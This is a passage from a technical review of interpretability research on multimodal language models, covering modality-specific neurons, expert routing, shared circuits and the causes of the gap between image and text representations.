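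The fine-tuned versions were trained on 3,000 additional examples covering all four properties. Because this small set was enough to improve recognition of font and size, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the encoder already represented both and the model only lacked training in reporting them. Recognition of style hardly improved, so they conclude that the encoder can't represent it and may need a new design.

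The second conclusion goes too far. Zhou and colleagues looked at attention maps for six wrong answers, but attention maps cannot show what the visual tokens contain. Models have failed to report slant even when a linear probe could read it from their visual tokens almost perfectly, and the same could be true of bold type. Training a probe to tell bold from regular words would be a simple test. The style result may also reflect limited training, since at most about 750 of the examples concerned style.

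When Zhou and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter or doubled them, the letters changed size too, but the correct answers to the size questions stayed the same. They took GPT-5.2's fall to guessing on these questions as a sign that the model is tuned to one resolution, though a model that judged size perfectly from the image would also fail.

When a written word conflicts with its appearance, models tend to rely on the word. *Texture or Semantics?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 15 common fonts, and one part of the test shows the name of one font printed in another. Zhou and colleagues report that models tend to answer with the written name, and that all the Qwen models scored 6.7 percent on this part, the same as guessing. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on neutral sentences from 14.0 to 22.7 percent but made no difference when the text named a font. This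 fits a model whose heads are good at copying words and whose training has given it little need to learn the names of fonts.

There is even less evidence on handwriting. In the closest study, *Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cut up, recombined and overlaid English words and Chinese characters so that people could still read them. Models that did well on clean text failed badly on the altered text, so their word recognition depends more on intact shapes than people's does. The experiment doesn't show whether the models have a feature for handwriting.

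### What stays visual once the word is known

Models clearly keep some visual information about a word after recognising it. Models that transcribe a word can nearly always also name its colour. They must also track its position, because transcribing a page requires finding the next word at each step. In the experiment by Huangfu and colleagues, substituting values changed the model's scores only at the patches showing the character it was about to write.

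A model may also have a feature for the presence of writing, regardless of the words. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Steinberg and Gal found that a single direction accounted for 73 percent of the variation between pictures with writing and the same pictures without it. One direction can differ only in strength from image to image, so it can't identify which of thousands of words is present, but it could reflect how much writing there is. Removing it at layer 17 lowered accuracy on text by 32 points, perhaps because later heads use it to find the words. Steinberg and Gal did not test whether it also activates when the same words are given as ordinary text. If it is specific to images, it should not.

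The same test is missing for features found on text tokens. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* found 1,070 features in PaliGemma 2 that are more active on questions about writing in images, using the same comparison with the original language model that isolated spatial features. Removing each of the top five lowered accuracy on the matching kind of text by 17 points on average and changed accuracy on general questions about images by less than 2 points. This shows that the features matter for reading, but not that they are visual, since they might be equally important for copying a word from the prompt.

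After a model recognises a word, some of the information it keeps about that word is still specific to vision, at least the word's colour and its place in the image. There is too little evidence to tell whether the same is true of font, size, style and handwriting, because most of it comes from models' answers and not from their hidden states. A researcher could test this by using the verbalization lens to change a printed "bakery" into "library" inside the model and then asking about the lettering. If the model reported the new word in the old font, as it gave the iPod the ant's colour, the word and its appearance would be stored separately.

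## Neurons, experts and circuits that serve one modality

A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" can activate the same feature even if different parts of the network produce it. The evidence so far has mostly concerned what hidden states contain. To see how a model produces those contents, researchers examine individual neurons, larger subnetworks called experts, and circuits, which are sets of parts that together carry out a task. Much of this structure appears to serve only one modality, though some parts serve both, such as the attention heads that copy out printed words and also name objects.

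### Sorting neurons by what activates them

Most neurons in a language model belong to its feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after attention has moved information between tokens. In simplified form, neuron i changes a hidden state h like this:

h ← h + σ(rᵢ·h) wᵢ

The neuron reads the direction rᵢ and writes the direction wᵢ. Its activation is σ(rᵢ·h), where the function σ mostly lets positive values through.

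Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified all 352,256 of these neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran the model on 23,000 COCO images with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 examples that most activated each neuron. With activations scaled from 0 to 10, an example counted as visual if more than four visual tokens scored above 2 and the text tokens showed little activation. It counted as text if more than two text tokens scored above 3 and the visual tokens showed little activation. If 45 of a neuron's 50 examples are visual, its probability of being a visual neuron is 90 percent. The table shows the share of neurons assigned to each class with a probability above 80 percent.

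| Class | Share of neurons | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | One responds to patches showing lamps |
| Text | 14.2% | One responds to the first word of each sentence |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | One responds to doughnuts in the picture and in the text |
| Unknown | 5.7% | Weak responses to both |

The remaining 69 percent had no clear class. Among the 10,000 or so clearest neurons of each kind, visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones, while multimodal neurons were most common in the late layers. Shared features in LLaVA-NeXT similarly increase with depth.

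The proportions depend on the cut-offs, which are stricter for the strength of text activations than for visual ones. Neurons that activate weakly can also still matter. When Xu and colleagues removed the 6.4 percent of neurons most likely to be unknown, accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6 to 61.3 percent, though removing the same number of random neurons lowered it further, to 57.7 percent.

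Ablation can test whether neurons linked to a modality matter. *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) scored every neuron separately for text, images, video and audio, combining how often it was active, how strongly, and how much attention its tokens received. Switching off only 2 percent of neurons, chosen by these scores, cut performance from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. These neurons are evidently important, but the drop doesn't show that they serve a single modality, because a neuron can score highly for both images and text.

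Research on multilingual models gives another reason for caution. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Le and Li intervened on neurons that other researchers had selected for being active mainly on one language, and found almost no effect specific to that language.

### The same fact from a name or a picture

A user can ask about a landmark by naming it or by showing a photograph. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model uses the same neurons to retrieve a fact about the landmark in both cases. They wrote three versions of each question: one with the name and no image, one with an image and a phrase such as "the object in the image", and one with both the image and the name.

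They then scored each neuron's contribution to the answer:

contribution = σ(rᵢ·h) × (wᵢ·u)

where h is the hidden state at the last token and u is the output layer's vector for the answer. A neuron scores highly if it is active and writes in the direction of the answer. In InstructBLIP, the 50 highest-scoring neurons for the name and the 50 for the picture had an overlap of only 0.018, where 1 means identical sets. With the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 0.022. It was also low in LLaVA-1.5, but around 0.3 in Qwen-VL, so the separation varies a good deal between models.

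Fu and colleagues conclude that these models store knowledge about an entity in separate pathways for each modality, but another of their results points to a simpler explanation. When the question contained both the image and the name, InstructBLIP's top neurons had an overlap of about 0.93 with those for the image alone and almost none with those for the name alone. The neurons may therefore depend on whether the prompt contains an image, and not on how the model identifies the landmark. Adding an irrelevant photograph to the text-only question would separate these explanations.

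Editing tests more directly whether a model stores a fact twice, because changing one copy should then leave the other intact. Fu and colleagues compared FiNE, which edits important neurons without separating them by modality, with their own method, DECODE, which edits the visual and text neurons in two stages. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new fact, in percent.

| Model | Edit | Name only | Image and name |
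|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 |
| | DECODE, visual neurons only | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| | DECODE, text neurons only | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| | DECODE, both | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| | DECODE, visual neurons only | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| | DECODE, text neurons only | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| | DECODE, both | 94.5 | 91.1 |

DECODE works best overall when it edits both sets of neurons, which supports the idea that each modality relies partly on its own neurons. But the results of editing only one set are hard to reconcile with fully separate storage. The two sets barely overlap in InstructBLIP, yet after an edit to only the visual neurons, the model gave the new fact in answer to 86.7 percent of text-only questions. Transfer was weaker in LLaVA-1.5, especially from text to images.

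Some of the transfer may come from edits that change too much. Fu and colleagues compared the models' answers to unrelated questions before and after editing. The visual-only edits scored between about 46 and 51 on a similarity scale that goes up to 100.

The largest failure in the study occurred with SERAC, a method that stores edits in an external memory instead of changing neurons, and uses a classifier to decide when to apply them. With SERAC, InstructBLIP gave the new fact 99.6 percent of the time when it had the image and the name, but only 28.1 percent of the time from text alone. The classifier probably caused this failure.

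### How a model routes tokens to experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, specialised parts are easier to observe, because the model explicitly selects which parts process each token. Such a model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts. A small trained component, the router, scores them all for each token:

p = softmax(W h)

The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

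Some designers reserve certain experts for images and others for text. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey, also describes models whose experts specialise without such a rule. A router can easily separate the two modalities because a linear probe can already tell visual tokens from text before the first layer, and the router computes its scores from the same hidden states with a linear map.

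### Specialisation by layer

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained mixture-of-experts models on images and text from the start, with eight experts per layer and one expert per token. Their training rewarded even use of the experts but did not tell the router which tokens came from images. To measure specialisation, they took the share p of an expert's tokens that came from images and computed

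1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An expert scores 0 if it receives equal numbers of image and text tokens, 0.53 if 90 percent of its tokens come from one modality, and 1 if all of them do. In a model with a billion active parameters, the average score was highest in the early layers, fell through the middle and rose again in the last layers. The first layer had the most experts devoted to one modality.

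Shukor and colleagues also trained models with a fixed rule that sent image tokens to one feed-forward network and text tokens to another. Models with learned routers did better than these on captions and on documents that mix images with text. Some separation seems to help, but forcing it in every layer prevents useful sharing between modalities.

Other models show partly similar patterns. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that visual experts cluster in the early and last layers, while experts for mathematics cluster in the middle and hardly overlap with them. A maths problem given as an image may therefore activate too few of the maths experts. *MoEMB* (2026) studied a model that turns inputs into vectors for search, and found that experts were strongly separated by modality in the early layers and shared deeper in the network. The router sent photographs and videos to many of the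 same experts but routed document pages differently.

The depth pattern isn't universal. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models to generate images as well as text. Their early layers contained mostly text experts, and visual and shared experts became more common in later layers. Learned routing again performed better than hand-designed separations.

### How exclusive the experts are

Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, counted how often each expert in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B processed tokens from equal samples of image patches and text. The share of each expert's activations that came from text had a distribution with two peaks. In one peak, 462 experts, about 7.5 percent of the model's experts, took only 0 to 5 percent of their activations from text. In the other, 433 experts took 60 to 65 percent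 from text. With no specialisation, most experts would take about half.

Experts in the first peak process almost only images, but those in the second still take more than a third of their activations from images. Calling the second group text experts would therefore be misleading if it implied that they specialize in text as strongly as the first group specializes in images.

Gemma 4 also had two peaks, but most experts in Kimi-VL favoured neither modality strongly. Marsili and colleagues suggest that Kimi-VL has too few experts, with 64 per layer compared with 128 in the other two models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Shukor and colleagues trained had only eight experts per layer, and those experts still specialised.

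The training method can also determine whether experts specialize by modality. In *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*, Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) took a text-only model whose developers had randomly divided each feed-forward network into 16 experts, and trained it to generate images. In one version, they added small trainable matrices to the attention layers and applied them only to image tokens. Images and text then came to use largely different experts in the early and late layers, with more overlap in the middle layers. In layer 0, for example, experts 1, 2, 4 and 14 processed many image tokens but were among the least used for text.

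In the other version, the added matrices processed both kinds of token. Images and text then shared their most-used experts in the first layer, and the model's average score on text benchmarks fell from 60.5 to 45.1. The version with separate experts scored 60.3. Dutt and colleagues attribute the loss to images overwriting what the shared experts had learned. The comparison can't establish this, because the first version also kept text tokens out of the new attention matrices, and that alone could have preserved its scores.

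### Circuits for the same task

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B solve the same problem differently in images and in text, which neuron counts and routing statistics do not show. The five tasks, each with an image version and a text version, were counting, arithmetic, the order of objects in a scene, factual recall and sentiment. In the counting task, the model saw either a picture of several objects or a list such as "car flower banana", followed by the question "How many bananas are there?"

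For each version, they estimated how much every attention head and every neuron contributed to the correct answer at each position in the prompt. They then looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with activations from a prompt with a different answer. On average, the circuits contained 7 percent of the components for text and 15 percent for images.

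Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into three parts by position: the data (the picture or the list), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, adjusted so that random circuits of the same size score 0. Overall, image and text circuits shared 18 percent of their components. They then swapped one part at a time between the circuits and tested whether the circuits still worked.

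| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | After exchanging that part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0 | No better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Performance mostly preserved |
| Answer | 38% | Performance mostly preserved |

The words of the question are identical in the image and text versions, but the model components that matter most at those words are mostly different. The text circuit still worked when the researchers replaced these components with those from the image circuit, and vice versa. The model therefore contains several sets of components that can do the same job, and the modality affects which of them contribute most.

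Exchanging the data parts is less precise because no patch of a picture corresponds to a particular word in a list. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ignored position and activated the exchanged components at every data token. Still, performance dropped to the random baseline in all five tasks, which is strong evidence that the model processes the picture and the list with different components.

Low overlap could also partly reflect noise in how the method ranks components. Comparing two circuits found from separate sets of text prompts for the same task would show how much overlap to expect when the modality doesn't change.

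### A comparison with speech

This separation could be peculiar to vision, since images differ from text in many ways. Speech is a useful check because it can contain the same words as text. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied CosyVoice3, in which a small language model reads text and then generates 25 speech tokens per second. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on several layers. They classified a feature as audio if at least 80 percent of the 20 tokens that activated it most were speech tokens, as text if at most 20 percent were, and as mixed otherwise.

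Mixed features made up 42.6 percent of the total at layer 0 and peaked at 47.3 percent at layer 12. Between layers 14 and 20 their share fell from 40.9 to 4.1 percent, while audio features rose to 74.3 percent. In the last layer, text features made up 83.1 percent, but that figure is less reliable because the sequences available there were much shorter and contained mostly text tokens.

Single-modality features therefore also occur outside vision. The change with depth, however, is the opposite of that in LLaVA-NeXT. One likely reason is that CosyVoice3 produces speech, while LLaVA-NeXT produces text. Late layers may specialise in the kind of output the model generates.

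One mixed feature responded to the sounds "ohl" in both speech and writing, which is a convincing link. But many mixed features may respond to text and speech for unrelated reasons. Koriagin and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of layer 20's features and then use those descriptions to recognise new examples. The descriptions of mixed features scored only 0.558, where 0.5 is guessing, while those of text features scored 0.921.

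The audio features affect the output. Strengthening one at layer 20 raised the estimated probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.015 to 0.791. Adjusting another lengthened a passage from about 4 seconds to 10.6, or shortened it to 2.75, without changing the words. A written sentence usually doesn't specify laughter or speed, just as an image caption usually doesn't describe the weave of a carpet.

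### Different parts, same content

A neuron or expert can serve only one modality and still carry content that both modalities share. Suppose one neuron reads a direction found in image patches of dogs, another reads a direction found in the word "dog", and both write the same direction d. If each has an activation of 2, the hidden state gains 2d in either case, so later layers receive identical information even though neither neuron responds to both modalities. An expert that serves both modalities can also carry different content for each, because it contains many neurons. A picture of a dog and a legal contract could both pass through the same expert and activate different neurons inside it.

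The circuit exchanges show this kind of redundancy at the question and answer positions, where different components can support the same answer. The editing results are also consistent with it, at least in InstructBLIP, where changing the visual neurons changed most answers to text-only questions.

Experts that handle images respond to meaning as well as appearance. Marsili and colleagues compared 200 kinds of object and found that related kinds tended to use overlapping sets of experts, even when the objects looked as different as jellyfish and sea slugs. The correlation between semantic distance and overlap was modest, at −0.38. They also applied the logit lens to the router's weights for each expert and read off the ten most probable words. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, experts with mostly medical words were especially active on medical images. These labels connect the experts' activity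 on images with the meanings of words, but they are noisy, since the language model that sorted the words sometimes classed fragments such as "ness" as medical.

Specialised parts are most likely to mean specialised content at the data positions, because exchanging the parts there between the circuits failed completely. Even there, Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens became more similar to the matching text in later layers, though mostly after information from them had already passed to the question tokens. They therefore copied the visual tokens' hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and continued the model's computation. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap to the text versions.

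The experiment used the best pair of layers for each case, which would raise accuracy somewhat by luck alone, but the same procedure on text gave smaller gains in 79 percent of cases. The separate components therefore do produce part of the visual information the model needs, in a form the rest of the network can use, but in layers too late for the model to use it when processing the question.

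## Why modality-specific features survive training

Training leaves many features in a multimodal model that serve only one modality, even though the model could represent a picture of a dog and the word "dog" in the same way. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Images hold information that text lacks, the training loss doesn't measure how the model represents visual tokens, and the model sometimes has to distinguish image input from text input. The separation could also result from how encoders are initialized and trained, or from visual tokens carrying more meaning than words do when they enter the language backbone. More than one of these explanations can be true, since they may apply to different features.

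### Images and text carry different information

A photograph of a lawn shows an exact shade of green, while its caption gives the colour only as "green" or omits it. If a task depends on the shade, training should preserve that information. The model has no feature for that shade from text, so it needs one for images.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, turned this idea into a mathematical condition. They asked when a linear map, the simplest kind of projector, can convert one model's representation of every concept into another model's. Let vᵢ be the first model's vector for concept i and wᵢ the second model's. A linear map that sends every vᵢ to its wᵢ exists if and only if, for all numbers aᵢ,

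Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 0

For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, the same must hold in the second. The condition is necessary because a linear map sends sums to sums and zero to zero.

It isn't enough for the two models to share analogies. Gideoni and colleagues give an example with four concepts, which one model represents with single numbers and the other with pairs:

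| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

In both models, A is to B as C is to D, because B − A equals D − C. The first model represents A as 1 and D as 4, and the second represents A as (1, 1) and D as (4, 2). No linear map takes the first model's values to the second's, because a linear map that sends 1 to (1, 1) must send 4 to (4, 4). The second coordinate is information that the first model lacks, such as the lighting in a photograph.

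A linear map can still get from the pairs back to the single numbers by dropping the second coordinate. So it can map a representation with extra information onto a poorer one, but not the other way round. In a multimodal model, the projector maps images into the language model's space, so it may often be able to discard information that has no counterpart there.

### Similarities and analogies in real models

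A linear map also exists whenever the dot product of any two concepts is the same in both models. To see how far real models are from this, Gideoni and colleagues took COCO photographs and captions and computed the typical difference in cosine similarity:

√E[(f(x)·f(y) − g(x)·g(y))²]

Here f and g are two models, and x and y are two scenes, which each model receives either as photographs or as captions. The result for two text models was 0.05, and the table gives the other results as multiples of that baseline.

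| Models compared | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two vision models | 1.3 |
| A vision model and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| A vision model and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

For about 2 percent of pairs, the similarity of the images differed from the similarity of the captions by more than 0.4. In one extreme case, two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97.

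The contrast between 3.3 and 1.3 is weaker evidence than it seems. The two vision models are a larger and a smaller version of DINOv3, and the two text models are also closely related, so each pair should agree unusually well. The figure of 10.9 is a bigger problem because it comes from two models that both process images, so the measure must pick up more than the difference between images and text. One likely factor is that CLIP's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, which raises every similarity.

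Gideoni and colleagues next tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". They collected about 5 to 10 photographs for each of 746 concepts and averaged the photographs' vectors to represent the concept. For each of 15,455 analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", they computed B − A + C from the concepts' vectors and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts. Every text model solved more than 75 percent of the analogies, while every vision model solved less than 45 percent.

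Many of the concepts are hard to photograph, including countries, currencies and words like "unreasonable". The result therefore supports the claim that text contains information that images lack, but it provides little evidence about concepts that are easy to photograph, such as dogs or lawns. Under the condition above, it is also mainly evidence against a linear map from text to images. A map from images to text could still exist, because it only has to preserve the relations that hold among images.

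### Joining separately trained models

Most of these comparisons involve models trained separately, so they can't show what joint training would achieve. CLIP was trained on images and captions together, and its mismatch of 2.9 is only slightly lower. But CLIP's image encoders did best on analogies among the vision models, while its text encoders did worst among the text models. Training on both modalities evidently moves each encoder towards the other, so the data do not determine the whole difference.

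Gideoni and colleagues partly answer the objection with an experiment. They chose concepts that a vision model and a language model had each already learned, such as "zebra" and "pizza". They then connected the two models and trained them on image-text pairs, after removing every pair they could find that involved those concepts. If images and text had the same structure, the connection should also work for the missing concepts, much as a linear map between English and Spanish word embeddings can translate words it was not trained on. The table shows how often the connected models detected the concepts, in percent.

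| Model | Concepts removed | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8 | 81.0 |
| Small captioning model | 1.2 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with an image-only encoder | 21.5 | 87.3 |

One LLaVA model called a zebra a "black and white striped giraffe". It had evidently picked up the stripes and the general kind of animal, but couldn't connect them with the right name. More elaborate projectors hardly helped the small captioning model, which reached at most 2.2 percent. LLaVA scored higher, but a stricter filter roughly halved its score, so part of the original score may come from examples that the first filter missed.

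This is good evidence that a projector learns many connections concept by concept. The connections can still be learned, since the same models learned them easily from the full data. Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders and found that those whose encoders were more similar to the language model did better on four benchmarks of typical visual failures. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge they have not shown that increasing the similarity would fix the failures.

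If a feature is specific to images because text rarely contains the same information, it should become shared once text regularly supplies that information. Researchers could test this by training a model on captions that give the exact shade of every object. If the model still had unrelated features for a shade in pictures and the same shade in words, this explanation would be wrong for colour.

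### A loss that scores only text

A generative model's loss usually measures only how well it predicts text, so visual tokens have to help with that prediction but don't have to resemble words. Once the predictions are good, the loss creates no further pressure to move the visual tokens closer to text.

The best evidence comes from VISTA, the method in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. Its extra loss removed a mismatch that ordinary training had left in place. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports another sign that the usual loss neglects visual tokens. An image's visual tokens become more alike as they pass through the layers, which the paper interprets as a gradual loss of visual information. It proposes an extra task in which the model reconstructs masked visual tokens. The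 paper also warns that a model might satisfy such a task by making all its visual tokens nearly identical, so applying a loss to visual tokens doesn't guarantee that they stay informative.

A text-only loss explains why the distance between visual tokens and words persists, but not why it exists in the first place, because separation also occurs in models trained without such a loss. CLIP's loss acts directly on its image vectors, yet CLIP still has a large modality gap. Chameleon and Emu3 learn to predict image symbols as well as text, and both have a modality direction whose removal changes their answers.

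If the loss does not depend on how far visual tokens are from the word embeddings, projectors trained from different random initializations should place the tokens at different distances while performing equally well. If the distance were always the same, something would have to be keeping the tokens there.

### Knowing the source

A model that represented a picture and its caption identically could not reliably tell a user what the caption says. Training could therefore preserve some difference between the two because it is useful. In experiments by Hua and colleagues, changing the hidden states at the modality markers could make a model name the wrong source, which supports this explanation.

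The need to track whether a token came from an image or text doesn't explain most of the separation, because one direction, or a marker before each source, is enough to record this. The model doesn't need thousands of image-only features or different neurons for images and text to do it. The pressure to track sources may also be weak in ordinary training, where a caption usually agrees with its picture and confusing the two raises the loss only slightly.

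VISTA could be used to test this idea. If models trained with its extra loss could still tell a picture from a conflicting caption as well as before, then they do not identify the source by the distance that VISTA removes. A drop in selectivity would suggest that they do, provided that the models still understood both inputs equally well.

### Encoders that start apart

Researchers have studied the origin of the modality gap most closely in contrastive models. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) traced it to the network's initialisation, before training begins. A neural network with random weights tends to map all its inputs to vectors that point in similar directions, so its outputs occupy a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised image network, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Liang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a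 random layer with a common type of activation function usually increases the cosine similarity between two vectors, so the effect builds up with depth.

The position of the cone that a network's embeddings occupy depends on the network's random initial weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised a network 25 times and gave it the same data each time, they got 25 separate cones. The embeddings from CLIP's image and text encoders therefore start apart because of random initialisation, not because one encodes images and the other text.

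To separate the effect of the starting point from that of training, they trained CLIP-style models on COCO in two ways. The distance below is between the average image vector and the average caption vector, where all vectors have length 1.

| Starting point | Distance before training | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random start | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Captions rotated onto the images | 0.04 | 0.75 |

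The starting point matters, since removing the initial gap cut the final gap by more than 40 percent. But a large gap appeared even when the modalities started together, so training also creates one.

Liang and colleagues identified the contrastive loss as a likely reason. CLIP's loss was lowest at the model's original distance of 0.82 between image and caption vectors, and it rose when they moved the vectors closer together. This effect depended on the temperature, the constant τ in the loss. At CLIP's low temperature of 0.01, the loss kept the modalities apart, while fine-tuning at 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a small simulation, the loss pushed the modalities apart only when some images were closer to the wrong captions than to their own.

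### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that incomplete captions are the main cause of the separation between image and text vectors. An image encoder has no information about which details of a photograph the caption will mention, so it can't match the caption's vector exactly. Once the matching pairs are as similar as training can make them, the loss can fall further only if mismatched images and captions become less similar. The loss compares images only with captions, never with other images, so reducing it further moves the two modalities apart.

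They tested the argument on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and other properties. They kept the pictures the same and changed how many of these properties the captions listed. More complete captions produced a smaller gap, and with full captions, training closed even a large initial gap. They then trained three CLIP models on real web images, using the whole caption, half of it or a quarter of it, and fuller captions again produced a smaller gap.

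The gap may help the model. If four captions fit a picture equally well, the best prediction gives each a probability of a quarter. A model can express this uncertainty by raising the temperature, but that affects every picture. Lowering the similarity between one picture and its caption affects only that picture, and also widens the gap. When Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on shortened captions, the gap grew more if they froze the temperature, which fits this explanation.

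*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found a gap after training even in an idealised case without the causes that earlier work had proposed, including the separate starting cones. This result is harder to explain by incomplete captions, and the paper concludes that the contrastive loss itself is responsible. Yet the same kind of loss closed the gap in the digit experiment. Temperature could account for some of the disagreement, so the two set-ups need to be compared at matched temperatures. If a gap persisted in that comparison with complete captions, it would show that incomplete captions are not necessary.

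### Images and captions in different dimensions

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) work out where contrastive training would end if it reached the lowest possible loss. They prove that the gap would shrink to zero with perfectly flexible encoders, and also if each modality had to stay in a cone, wherever the cones started. So the starting cones alone can't keep the modalities apart if training reaches that minimum.

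This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that closing CLIP's gap raises the loss. They shifted all the vectors of one modality by the same amount, whereas Yi and colleagues allow every vector to move independently. A uniform shift can raise the loss even when another arrangement of the vectors would lower it.

Yi and colleagues instead blame dimension collapse, the tendency of trained encoders to use only some of the available dimensions. If images and captions use different dimensions, they can't fully overlap. For example, let s be a direction that both modalities use, a one that only images use and b one that only captions use:

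image = 0.6s + 0.8a
caption = 0.6s + 0.8b

If a and b are 60 degrees apart and both are perpendicular to s, the image and its caption have a cosine similarity of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. If only the shared part of each is kept and rescaled, both become s and their cosine similarity is 1.

When Yi and colleagues applied this kind of projection to CLIP, the angle between the image and text averages on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 74.7 to 5.4 degrees, and classification accuracy fell from 89.0 to 86.4 percent. Shifting one modality onto the other reduced the angle almost as much, to 7.0 degrees, but lowered accuracy further, to 81.0 percent. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the projection reduced the angle only from 71.0 to 50.4 degrees and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

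The proof assumes that the smallest angle between the two sets of dimensions is above zero, but the theory most needs to explain why training can't rotate the two sets together. Incomplete captions could be the reason, because details that appear only in images need dimensions that captions don't need. In that case, dimension collapse and unequal information would be parts of one explanation. If researchers found a persistent gap between images and captions even though both occupied exactly the same dimensions, dimension collapse could not be its cause.

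### From contrastive encoders to language backbones

CLIP's modality gap does not explain the distance between visual tokens and word embeddings in a model such as LLaVA. The gap is between CLIP's image and text embeddings, and LLaVA keeps CLIP's image encoder but discards its text encoder. LLaVA's projector can also cancel any constant offset inherited from CLIP by adding a constant vector to every visual token. Visual tokens from DINOv2 also begin far from text features, although DINOv2 never had a text encoder.

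The general idea of separate starting points might still apply. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* attributes the poor fit between visual tokens and the language model's own features to the projector, and finds it mainly in the early layers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, make a stronger claim. They define the gap as the distance between the averages of two modalities divided by their typical spread:

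Δ = ‖c₁ − c₂‖ / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Researchers have proved that separate encoders produce a positive expected gap between the two modalities' embeddings at the input. If both modalities instead draw their embeddings from one shared table, the expected gap approaches zero as the vocabularies grow. They also argue that the initial gap, or its near absence, persists through all the layers.

The second part of the argument is doubtful. It assumes that the layers are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they can increase the distance between two vectors by at most a fixed factor. This limits how much a gap can grow but doesn't stop it from shrinking, and in many models the gap between visual tokens and text does narrow in the middle layers. The result for a shared table is also about expected values at the start of training. Training can then separate the two groups, as it seems to have done in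 Chameleon and Emu3, which both use a shared vocabulary.

Li and colleagues tested their design on DNA sequences and text, where it outperformed models with a separate DNA encoder. DNA sequences already consist of discrete letters, so the researchers avoided the errors that come from converting images into symbols. The results may therefore not carry over to photographs.

### Visual tokens that arrive with meaning

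Visual tokens enter the language backbone with more context than word embeddings do. Shanbhag and colleagues call this a difference in semantic density and argue that it contributes to the modality gap. In their view, the early layers mainly determine what the words mean, and later layers process the visual tokens, which need less work.

Shanbhag and colleagues first looked at the nearest neighbours of text and image tokens at the input of PaliGemma-3B. The nearest neighbours of words such as "ocean" and "philosophy" were mostly other forms of the same word, followed by meaningless fragments such as "pq". For a patch showing a blueberry, the nearest patches showed related parts of the image. This comparison is not quite fair, since patches can be close because they share a colour or texture, whereas the word test was about meaning. The researchers also picked the patches by hand.

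In the smaller model, layer 7 changed the text tokens sharply but hardly changed the visual tokens. In PaliGemma2-10B, however, the early layers made large updates to the visual tokens. Even in the smaller model, the stability of the visual tokens is not good evidence that they carry meaning, because it may only reflect their norm, as Fan and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5.

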